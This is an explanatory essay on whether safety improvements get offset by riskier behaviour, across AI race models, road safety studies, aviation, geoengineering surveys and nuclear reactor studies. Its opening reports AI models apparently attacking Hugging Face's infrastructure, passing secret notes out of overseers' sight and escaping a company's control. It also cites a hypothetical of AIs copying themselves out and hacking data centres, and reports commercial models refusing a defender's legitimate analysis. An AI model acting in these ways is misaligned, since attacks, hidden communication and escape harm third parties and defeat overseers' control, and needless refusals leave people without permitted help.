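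On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack, before the company knew whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. OpenAI says its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know about the outside breach until Hugging Face disclosed it.

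The incident did lead to more caution, at least at first. OpenAI introduced strict controls on its infrastructure and accepted that they would slow its research. But *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Little about them had been disclosed to the public. Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of an AI system that looks for suspicious activity. Safety work of that kind produces warning signs by finding failures that people would otherwise miss.

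Relying on accidents as warnings also means accepting harm to people who never agreed to it. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace stolen credentials and bring in outside investigators. Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The forum post expresses hope for a more severe warning, such as AI systems that copy themselves out of a company and hack data centres before someone contains them, but nobody can ensure that such an incident would do only enough harm to serve as a warning.

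Control techniques are meant to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. The post suggests that companies should probably not use them until AI could take over the world without them. The author is unsure when that will be, and a company that waited too long would have no protection when it most needed it. The author also acknowledges that small early failures can prompt work that prevents bigger ones, and for this reason expects ordinary safety work to do some harm, though only slight. Taken further, the same reasoning would count against fixing almost any visible fault in a dangerous technology.

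### When only careful firms adopt new methods

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), another forum post, argues that safety research can help reckless companies win. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. When researchers show that AI needs more safeguards, careful companies add them and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them. Investors then prefer the faster companies, whose better models also help with further research, so their lead grows. The post argues that careful companies would have a better chance of staying ahead if there were less safety research.

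New safeguards increase total risk only if the added danger from a reckless company being more likely to lead outweighs the reduced risk at companies that adopt them. As an invented example, suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless leader has a 30% chance, and each is equally likely to lead. The total risk is 20%. If safeguards cut the careful company's risk to 4% and the reckless company doesn't adopt them, total risk rises only if the careful company's chance of leading falls from 50% to below about 38%. The post's argument therefore depends on a large loss of competitiveness, which the post doesn't measure.

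Some evidence suggests that safeguards can lose a company business. The post cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a less restricted, openly available competitor, though it said this was not an argument against safeguards.

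Weak safety can also slow a company down, as it did when OpenAI had to tighten its controls after the incident. According to the post, failures might set reckless companies back and customers might prefer safer ones, but probably neither effect is strong enough. The post also says research might make safety testing cheaper. That would narrow the gap between careful and reckless companies, so the argument applies mainly to research that adds expensive requirements.

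Rivals do not necessarily speed up when a careful company slows down. In Gan's main example, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the commercial prize were smaller, the rivals might respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

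### What a binding limit changes

A limit that applies to every competitor can stop them from turning a safety gain into more risk. If a rule kept Gan's three companies at 50%, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%, and the companies could not offset any of that gain by racing faster. In the made-up race between bold and cautious versions, a ban on anything with more than a 2% chance of disaster would keep total risk at 2% while researchers cut the bold version's risk from 25% to 15%.

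A technical limit can have the same effect. In Modeling Cooperation's model, as in Trammell's, safety improvements always reduce risk once further performance gains would be too expensive. However, some of that reduction could be lost if the safety research also helped companies get past the limit.

Requiring safety work reduces risk less when the speed of development is not also limited. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up safety controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan calculates that requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would reduce the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on capability research would reduce it to about 4%.

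A common rule would also address much of the argument about uneven adoption, since careful companies would no longer bear the burden alone. As for warning signs, a law could require companies to report failures before anyone suffers serious harm. According to Booth, California's and New York's laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, because they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The New York law's sponsor said an earlier version that the legislature passed would have required disclosure.

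Any limit has to be strict enough to change what companies do, and someone has to enforce it. Gan points out that if everyone else obeys a common rule, a company that secretly breaks it still improves its chance of winning. Foreign competitors outside the rule create a similar problem, but Gan's model does not include them.

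## Accident records after safety improvements

In Gan's model, racing AI companies offset part of a safety gain. Researchers have tried for decades to measure the same effect on roads, where millions of people use one technology and governments count the deaths. Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) makes 24 comparisons of the actual results of changes to cars or roads with what engineers would have expected if nobody altered their behaviour. Sometimes people offset none of a safety gain, and sometimes they offset part or all of it. In a few cases they offset more than all of it, so a safety measure led to extra accidents.

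### Peltzman and the first US car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windscreen that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

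In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether US car safety rules had reduced road deaths. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the rules, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the share of young people in the population. He then compared the model's projected death rate for the following years with the actual one. The actual rate was no lower, so he concluded that drivers' responses and other offsets had cancelled virtually the whole benefit. His figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and more non-fatal accidents happened, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

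The conclusion depends on the projection being right, because anything missing from the model that pushed deaths up in the late 1960s would look just like reckless driving. National totals also mix new cars with old ones that lacked the devices. Leon Robertson criticized the study in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). His *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) uses more detailed data, from 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and accounts for each vehicle's type and age. Vehicles that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, where Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson put the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths.

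Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used yearly data, as Peltzman had. They found some riskier driving, but the devices' direct benefit appeared to far outweigh it. Because similar data had led to very different answers, researchers needed a better comparison than one country before and after a change.

### Seat-belt laws

New York passed the first state seat-belt law in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. This allowed Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, to compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. They also had survey data on belt use in each state.

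States and years with higher seat belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Some earlier researchers had read this pattern as a sign of risk compensation. Cohen and Einav instead isolated the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else raised it by about 11.

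When a law raised seat belt use, fewer people died in cars. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who gain nothing from a driver's belt but would suffer from careless driving, did not change significantly. This second estimate is less precise. In one version of the calculation, the rise in deaths outside cars equalled about 13% of the fall inside them, and in another, deaths outside cars fell slightly. Chance could explain either figure, so more careless driving could still have offset a modest part of the benefit.

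In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The stronger laws cut deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%, while the effect of the weaker ones depended on the statistical method. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis showed a rise in deaths among people outside cars after a state moved from a weaker law to a stronger one.

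Belts still saved fewer lives than officials had expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4% to 8% of road deaths. The government's figure was 5,536 lives, or 14%. Assuming that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, as crash tests suggest, would give about 14%.

Risk compensation may not explain the whole gap, part of which probably comes from who wears belts. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that police reports cover only people who crash. If careful drivers are more likely to wear belts and tend to have milder crashes, comparing belted and unbelted victims overstates the belt's effect, because some of the difference comes from the driver's caution. Their review finds that crash tests and police reports put the reduction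 in deaths at 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states put it at around 10%. They present this contrast as a sign of bias, though they acknowledge that the studies measure different things. The larger figure is the benefit to one person of wearing a belt, while the smaller one, in Cohen and Einav's study, is the effect on a whole state when some more of its people wear them. It is fairer to compare the 14% that officials expected with the 4% to 8% that Cohen and Einav found.

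The measured benefit of a safety feature can depend heavily on which drivers have it. In 2004 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that side airbags cut deaths by 45%. Its estimate fell to 37% in 2006, 31% in 2008 and 25% in 2010. Mannering suggests in *Perspectives on highway safety* (2024) that the safest drivers bought side airbags first, so the early figures partly reflected their safer driving.

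### Anti-lock brakes and racing cars

Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes, whereas a seat belt helps only in a crash. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. One German forecast was that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial in Munich that assigned taxi drivers at random to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cabs. From 1981 to 1983, according to Evans, the cabs with the new brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall change in number. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans judged that harm fell, but by less than expected. The researchers studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986 and identified six ways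 drivers compensated. Some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) cites an analysis of US crash records in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. To test whether people were driving faster because of the brakes, researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and used number plates to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate NHTSA experiment, people drove a car for a month with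 anti-lock brakes and a month without, and the researchers found no significant difference in how they drove.

Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers on real roads were not compensating for anti-lock brakes by driving less carefully. Many drivers knew little about the brakes, and 18% of those in a national survey did not know whether their own car had them. An analysis published in 2000 also found that the brakes now seemed to reduce run-off-road crashes.

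Experience with the brakes may explain why the Munich drivers behaved differently. In a test-track experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, people who had practised emergency stops with anti-lock brakes drove faster, but people who had only heard an explanation of the brakes did not. Taxi drivers, who drive for a living, would have had plenty of time to learn what the brakes could do. The matter is not settled, though. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers and concluded that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

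Stock-car racing avoids some of these difficulties. In NASCAR, the main US series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled and safety equipment is mandatory. Drivers also have much to gain from taking risks. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied how drivers responded as the cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), which summarises the study, a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, but injuries still fell. Five drivers whose careers spanned the whole period also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so bolder newcomers do not fully explain the result.

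If an accident is 10% less likely to injure the driver but accidents become 2% more common, injuries fall by about 8% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents offset roughly a fifth of the gain. A later study by Andrew Maness, reported by the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found that recklessness rose by up to 3.8% for each 10% improvement in safety. By the same calculation, that increase offset up to about a third of the gain.

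*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examined what happened after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but each race had more accidents, which put spectators and pit crews, whom the device did not protect, at greater risk.

### How much of the gain people gave back

Evans reports two other cases at the high end. In one experiment, drivers pulling out in front of an oncoming car accepted a gap 0.37 seconds shorter when their own car accelerated faster. The faster acceleration had added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, so they used up about three-quarters of the gain. In the other case, a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted crossings, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel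 secure without making drivers more careful.

| Safety improvement | Share of the expected gain that people gave back |
|---|---|
| First US car safety rules | Nearly all (Peltzman), or a small part (Crandall and Graham) |
| Seat-belt laws | None that researchers could clearly detect |
| Safer racing cars | About a fifth to a third |
| Quicker acceleration | About three-quarters |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | All of the fall in crashes, but only part of the fall in harm |
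| Painted pedestrian crossings | More than all |

In the better-designed studies, drivers most often offset part of the safety gain, and how much they offset seems to depend on what they notice. Evans expects drivers to respond strongly to improvements that they can feel and that make a crash less likely, such as better brakes or tyres. He expects them to respond little to devices that only make a crash less deadly, because they rarely think about dying. Mannering likewise thinks people compensate most for features that help them drive, such as automatic braking, and less for passive ones like airbags.

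Evans firmly rejects the theory that drivers always return to a fixed level of risk. If they did, road safety could hardly have improved as it has. Deaths per mile on US roads were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988.

### New use that safety made possible

Over those years, annual deaths on US roads rose from about 13,000 to about 47,000, because Americans drove far more. Safer cars and roads may have encouraged some of that driving, but higher incomes, cheaper cars and the growth of suburbs must have mattered too. Cohen and Einav, like many other traffic researchers, measured deaths per mile. That is a good way to tell whether people drive more dangerously, but it misses any extra deaths from people driving further.

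With the miners' safety lamp, the new use was itself dangerous. Coal seams give off methane, and a candle flame could make it explode. In late 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy found that fine wire gauze around a flame cooled the burning gas enough to stop it from igniting the gas outside. A House of Commons committee reported in 1835 that mining accidents in Durham and Northumberland killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20%.

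People have disagreed ever since about the cause of the extra deaths. The lamp let mine owners work gassy seams that had been too dangerous for candles, so the extra deaths may have come from mining these seams. Some owners may also have relied on the lamp when they should have improved ventilation. The lamp was also less safe than it seemed, since a strong air current could push the flame through the gauze, and rust or rough handling could make holes in it. Miners also dug more coal in the later period, so deaths per ton may have risen less than the total, or even fallen.

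The totals can't separate these explanations, and a single accident can change them substantially. An explosion at Felling colliery in 1812 killed 92 people, about as many as the whole difference between the two periods. The record therefore shows that the lamp did not bring the fall in deaths people had hoped for, but it doesn't show that mining with the lamp was more dangerous than mining without it.

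Levees also draw people to places they might otherwise have avoided. Georgic and Klaiber found that people built houses faster behind new US levees, but this does not by itself mean that flood damage rose. Suppose 100 houses flood once every ten years, and a levee then keeps out everything except one very large flood a century. If people build another 50 houses behind it, the average number flooded falls from 10 a year to 1.5. But the very large flood now reaches 150 houses instead of 100, and the water can come in suddenly if the levee breaks.

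Commercial flight is the clearest case of safety improving faster than use grew. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk per boarding fell by about 97%, so passenger numbers would have had to grow 39-fold to keep annual deaths the same. They grew about 11-fold, from roughly 400 million a year in the earlier period to 4.5 billion in 2019. At those traffic levels, the two rates imply about 1,100 deaths a year in the earlier period and 330 in the later one.

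Cheaper fares and rising incomes explain much of the growth in flying. But even if improved safety had caused all of it, passenger deaths would still have fallen. They fell only after a long rise, peaking in 1972, when accidents killed more than 2,000 people. This is consistent with Trammell's view that aviation followed a U-shape.

### What accident records can miss

People may take time to respond to a safety improvement, as in Trammell's model, and their response to a change in risk can also fade. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, drivers were unusually careful at first. According to Building Speed, car insurance claims fell by 40% but were back to normal after six weeks, and deaths returned to their earlier level within two years. Someone who studied only the first month would have concluded that the switch had made Swedish roads much safer.

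Other changes can hide people's response to safety improvements or be mistaken for it. US pedestrian deaths have risen by 80% since their low in 2009, while carmakers have been adding automatic braking and other safety features. Mannering thinks part of the reason is that drivers feel safer, but he also mentions distracting screens and larger, heavier vehicles. National death totals cannot show how much each contributed.

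Official estimates of lives saved have a related weakness because they treat the number of crashes as fixed. NHTSA calculates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The agency starts with the crashes that happened and estimates how many more people would have died in them without the technologies. If drivers would have had fewer crashes in less protected cars, the true number is smaller.

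Traffic researchers can detect a change of 5% or 10% because tens of thousands of people die on the roads every year. Frequent accidents also give drivers and regulators a chance to notice when they have become overconfident. Rare catastrophes, such as major nuclear accidents, happen too seldom for either. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and safety research halves it. If people then use the technology more and bring the risk back to 1%, there is a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years. If the risk stays at 0.5%, that chance is 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of which had happened.

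## Surveys and experiments on risk and acceptance

Researchers can use experiments to test whether people would accept a technology more readily if they heard it had become safer, something that cannot be determined from accident records.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students rated the risks and benefits to US society on separate 10-point scales, read a short text about each technology and then rated it again. Depending on the student's group, the texts described high risks, low risks, large benefits or small benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's good safety record, the federal regulators at every plant and the lack of health damage from the Three Mile Island accident. It left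 out the benefits of nuclear power.

After reading the text, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. The gap between the two ratings shrank from 2.23 points to 0.59. Nearly half of that change came from the higher benefit rating, although the text had not mentioned benefits.

Finucane and colleagues explain this with the affect heuristic. People draw on a general good or bad feeling about a technology when they judge its risks or benefits, so news that improves the feeling lowers the perceived risk and raises the perceived benefit. In a separate experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. Students who thought an item was riskier tended to think it less beneficial, especially when they had only about five seconds per rating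 (an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12 for those with unlimited time). People in a hurry presumably rely more on feeling.

Safety research that reassures people could therefore increase acceptance more than the drop in risk justifies, because it also makes the technology seem more useful. Research that uncovers a new danger could have the opposite effect.

Many students did not respond this way. Across all the texts, the rating a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. No group read a neutral text, so some of the change may have come from rating the same thing twice. The overall pattern still seems reliable. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship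 between judgements of risk and benefit.

Finucane and colleagues did not ask the students whether they would accept a new reactor. The students also read only one side of the argument, whereas the public also hears from critics and learns of events that can undercut reassurance. An official attempt to reassure the US public about reactors failed.

### Solar geoengineering

Experiments on solar geoengineering come closer to measuring acceptance, because participants say whether they support it. Most are about stratospheric aerosol injection, the spreading of fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Few people have heard of it, so most of what participants know about it may come from the short text they are given.

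*Public Response to Solar Geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Luke, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which a sample of Americans read a neutral description of aerosol injection. Some then read that it was safe, cheap and similar to what volcanoes do, and that it could reduce severe storms and habitat loss. Others read that it was risky, unproven and open to misuse, and that it might distract from cutting emissions. On a 7-point scale, the favourable text raised general support for aerosol injection by just over a quarter of a point. The unfavourable text lowered it by 1.04 points and support for research by nearly three-quarters of a point.

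The favourable text described aerosol injection as safe, but it did not make people less likely to believe that the technology could have dangerous side effects. It did make them more likely to see it as fast and cheap, and as a way to reduce droughts and storms. The small rise in support therefore probably came more from the promised benefits than from reassurance about safety. Since the text combined several arguments, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

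Five days later, the researchers surveyed the same people again, and the effect of the favourable text had disappeared. Most effects of the unfavourable text had gone too, but a more emotional version, which mentioned "rogue actors" and oil company profits, still reduced support. In this second survey, some respondents also read that top American scientists recommended studying aerosol injection. Among people who had earlier seen only the neutral description, this reduced belief in dangerous side effects but did not increase support for aerosol injection, research or a small balloon test flight.

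An earlier experiment also found that bad news had more effect than good news. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2022), in *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*, divided 1,075 Americans into eight groups. People who read that solar geoengineering could cause droughts and famines and damage the ozone layer scored 0.85 points lower on a 7-point measure of support for research than people who read only a definition. A text describing it as fast, effective and fairly cheap had no significant effect. Among people who read both texts, support was still 0.60 points lower, although a separate group had rated the two as about equally effective arguments. Adding a paragraph about the value of scientific research to the unfavourable text reduced the drop in support from 0.85 to 0.36 points.

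When safety research finds a new side effect of solar geoengineering, it may therefore reduce public support by more than removing an old one would raise it. This inference is tentative because neither experiment told people that scientists had found a safer kind of particle. Favourable messages can also be more persuasive as videos. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2024) tested three videos on 441 Americans and found that all of them strongly affected general support, including one in which scientific experts argued for more research.

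A related worry is that field research makes solar geoengineering seem normal and so prepares the public for its use. *Like diamonds in the sky?* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) tested reactions to such activities among 3,013 people, about a thousand each in Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most read a mock news report about releasing particles, and a control group read only a description of the technique. The reports differed in the country, in whether a university or a start-up was responsible, and in whether the project was a research trial with one balloon or a commercial venture with hundreds.

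Support did not differ significantly between the nine versions. A more detailed analysis found that involving a university instead of a start-up raised support by about 0.09 on a 5-point scale, while the difference between research and commercial use had no detectable effect. These results are evidence against the idea that one report of a field trial makes people much more accepting, but they are weak evidence about the effect of years of research and news coverage. A single question covered both development and deployment, so the results cannot show whether support changed for one but not the other.

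Respondents in Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States gave almost identical average ratings, judging that the risks slightly outweighed the benefits. Yet support for development and deployment averaged 3.43 out of 5 in Mexico, 2.94 in the United Kingdom and 2.99 in the United States. People who judge a technology equally risky can evidently still disagree about whether to use it, so a change in perceived risk may have different effects in different countries.

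When surveys ask about research and use separately, people tend to support research more than use. In a 2016 US survey summarised by Bolsen and colleagues, 81% supported research and 67% supported use. Describing the technology as natural or unnatural changed neither figure. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports more opposition to research than support for it in a survey of 3,076 people. The two surveys differ too much to establish a trend, but they show how far the answers can vary. CFG's *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* reports that Europeans generally accept research if it meets conditions such as independent review, and that many distinguish between indoor and outdoor tests.

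Support can also change without any new safety finding. *Exploring public perception of environmental technology over time* surveyed the same people repeatedly. Most at first reacted with strong negative emotions and rejected aerosol injection, but acceptance grew as those emotions faded, and it grew more when the gap between surveys was longer. If a reassuring safety study had come out during that gap, observers might have credited it with a change that would have happened anyway.

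Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, tested different arguments from Democratic and Republican sources on 2,123 US voters. Support depended far more on whether the source shared the voter's party than on the argument. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether learning about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to support emissions cuts.

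### Choices in a laboratory AI race

News articles about AI's promise or dangers can also change how much readers support its development. But such articles are a poor test of whether a safety label or certificate would lead people to use a particular system. A better test would offer people the same system with and without the label or certificate and record how much they used it and for what.

Developers' decisions matter at least as much as users' decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, each member of a pair chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that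 it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows a player's expected points if both players stuck to one choice throughout, and how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on.

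| Maximum risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two players who both stayed safe did much better than two who both took risks. But if a player's rival always chose unsafe development, the player did better by doing the same than by always staying safe, scoring 27 points instead of 5 when the maximum risk was 60% and 7 instead of 5 when it was 90%.

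Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe development significantly more often. However, these players took part on different dates, and a much larger share of them came from South Africa. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

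In the main analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in another analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, so part of it may reflect pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

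The evidence about falling behind is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose safe development, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (P = 0.048) and not significant in another (P = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to take risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

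The small response to risk suggests that these players would have offset very little of a safety gain. At the average rate of unsafe choices, a winner in the 60% group faced about a 33% chance of a setback (0.6 × 55.8%). That chance was 6.4% in the 10% group, and it would have been 5.6% if those players had chosen unsafe development only as often as the 60% group did. The extra risk-taking therefore offset only about 3% of the reduction, much less than in most of the road safety cases that Evans collected.

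Part of the reason is that players were already taking risks more than half the time, even when the maximum risk was 90%, so they had less room to increase their risk-taking, like the bitter rivals in race theory. They also had only two options, so a player who chose unsafe development in every round could not respond to lower risk by doing something riskier, whereas an AI company could build a more powerful model.

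People also responded to risk much less sharply than a calculating player would. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. When players follow earnings closely, the model predicts mostly unsafe choices up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none above that, partly because when winning is so dangerous, players earn more by staying half a step behind the rival and avoiding the risk. If real developers respond as weakly as the real players did, models with perfectly calculating developers, such as Trammell's, will overstate how much of a safety gain developers cancel out by taking more risk.

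However, the stakes were tiny, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. Each player saw only one level of risk, so nobody experienced a safety improvement partway through the race. Every player also had a rival, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much less risk people would have taken without one.

### From stated support to deployment

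Someone who supports a technology in a survey does not have to pay for it, live near it or vote for it. Respondents may also be answering questions about a subject they have never thought about. Only 17.6% of the people Baum and colleagues surveyed said they had heard of aerosol injection. A quarter-point rise that disappears within five days is unlikely to lead a government to start spraying particles, though a lasting shift of similar size might matter in a close vote.

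*Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* notes that political leaders often respond to public demands for action on climate change. But companies can act before most people know there is a decision to make. In April 2022, the start-up Make Sunsets released two balloons in Mexico to test aerosol injection, without the government's permission. Mexico banned further experiments after it found out. When Baum and colleagues surveyed the three countries in 2023, Mexicans were the most supportive of developing and deploying the technology, although they also attached the most importance to an international ban.

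For many technologies, nobody asks the public for approval. Airlines needed permission from the FAA, not from passengers, to fly twin-engine planes on longer routes, so evidence that engines had become more reliable could increase flying without changing passengers' beliefs about the risk.

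## Reactor safety studies and the growth of nuclear power

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued the federal permits that American electricity companies needed to build nuclear reactors, and it also had the job of promoting nuclear power. AEC officials hoped that safety studies would persuade the public and Congress to accept many more reactors. Researchers can check whether that happened by comparing the dates of the studies, reactor orders and opinion polls.

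### Distance, containment and liability

The first protection against reactor accidents was distance. In the late 1940s an AEC committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from any reactor by a distance in miles of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, a weapons site in Washington state, which needed five miles. A large power plant of the 1970s produced about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would have needed about 17 miles. By then 15 million Americans lived within 25 miles of an existing or planned reactor site. Nuclear power could hardly have grown on that scale under Teller's rule. Designers came to rely instead on the containment building, a nearly airtight shell around the reactor, which clearly made wider use of nuclear power possible.

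In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated for the AEC what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Its report, WASH-740, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaign newsletter, adds that the estimate assumed a reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city and included 43,000 injuries. The AEC polled experts on how likely such an accident was and settled on roughly one chance in a million per reactor per year. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be known.

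*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy requested WASH-740 as part of its work on the Price-Anderson Act, a law about who would pay for a nuclear accident. President Eisenhower signed the act in September 1957. It combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of government cover and limited a company's liability to that total. The worst case in WASH-740 would have cost more than 12 times that amount. Reactor manufacturers had told Congress that they would not risk their companies without such protection, so the limit probably removed a barrier to deployment. A frightening safety study can therefore help deployment if lawmakers respond by taking financial risk off the developer.

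The limit alone did not start a building boom. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 22 reactor orders in the eight years from 1958 to 1965, then 49 in the next two. Lower expected costs seem to have prompted the later orders. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that in December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a reactor at Oyster Creek that it expected to be cheaper to run than a conventional plant.

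### Emergency cooling in place of stronger containment

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update WASH-740. One member expected the safety systems in newer reactors to lower the damage estimates, though the AEC's head of reactor research had warned that they might not. The worst-case estimate rose because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the new worst case at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

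The AEC then tried to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely. A contractor using the limited operating data could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second method, which combined data with judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

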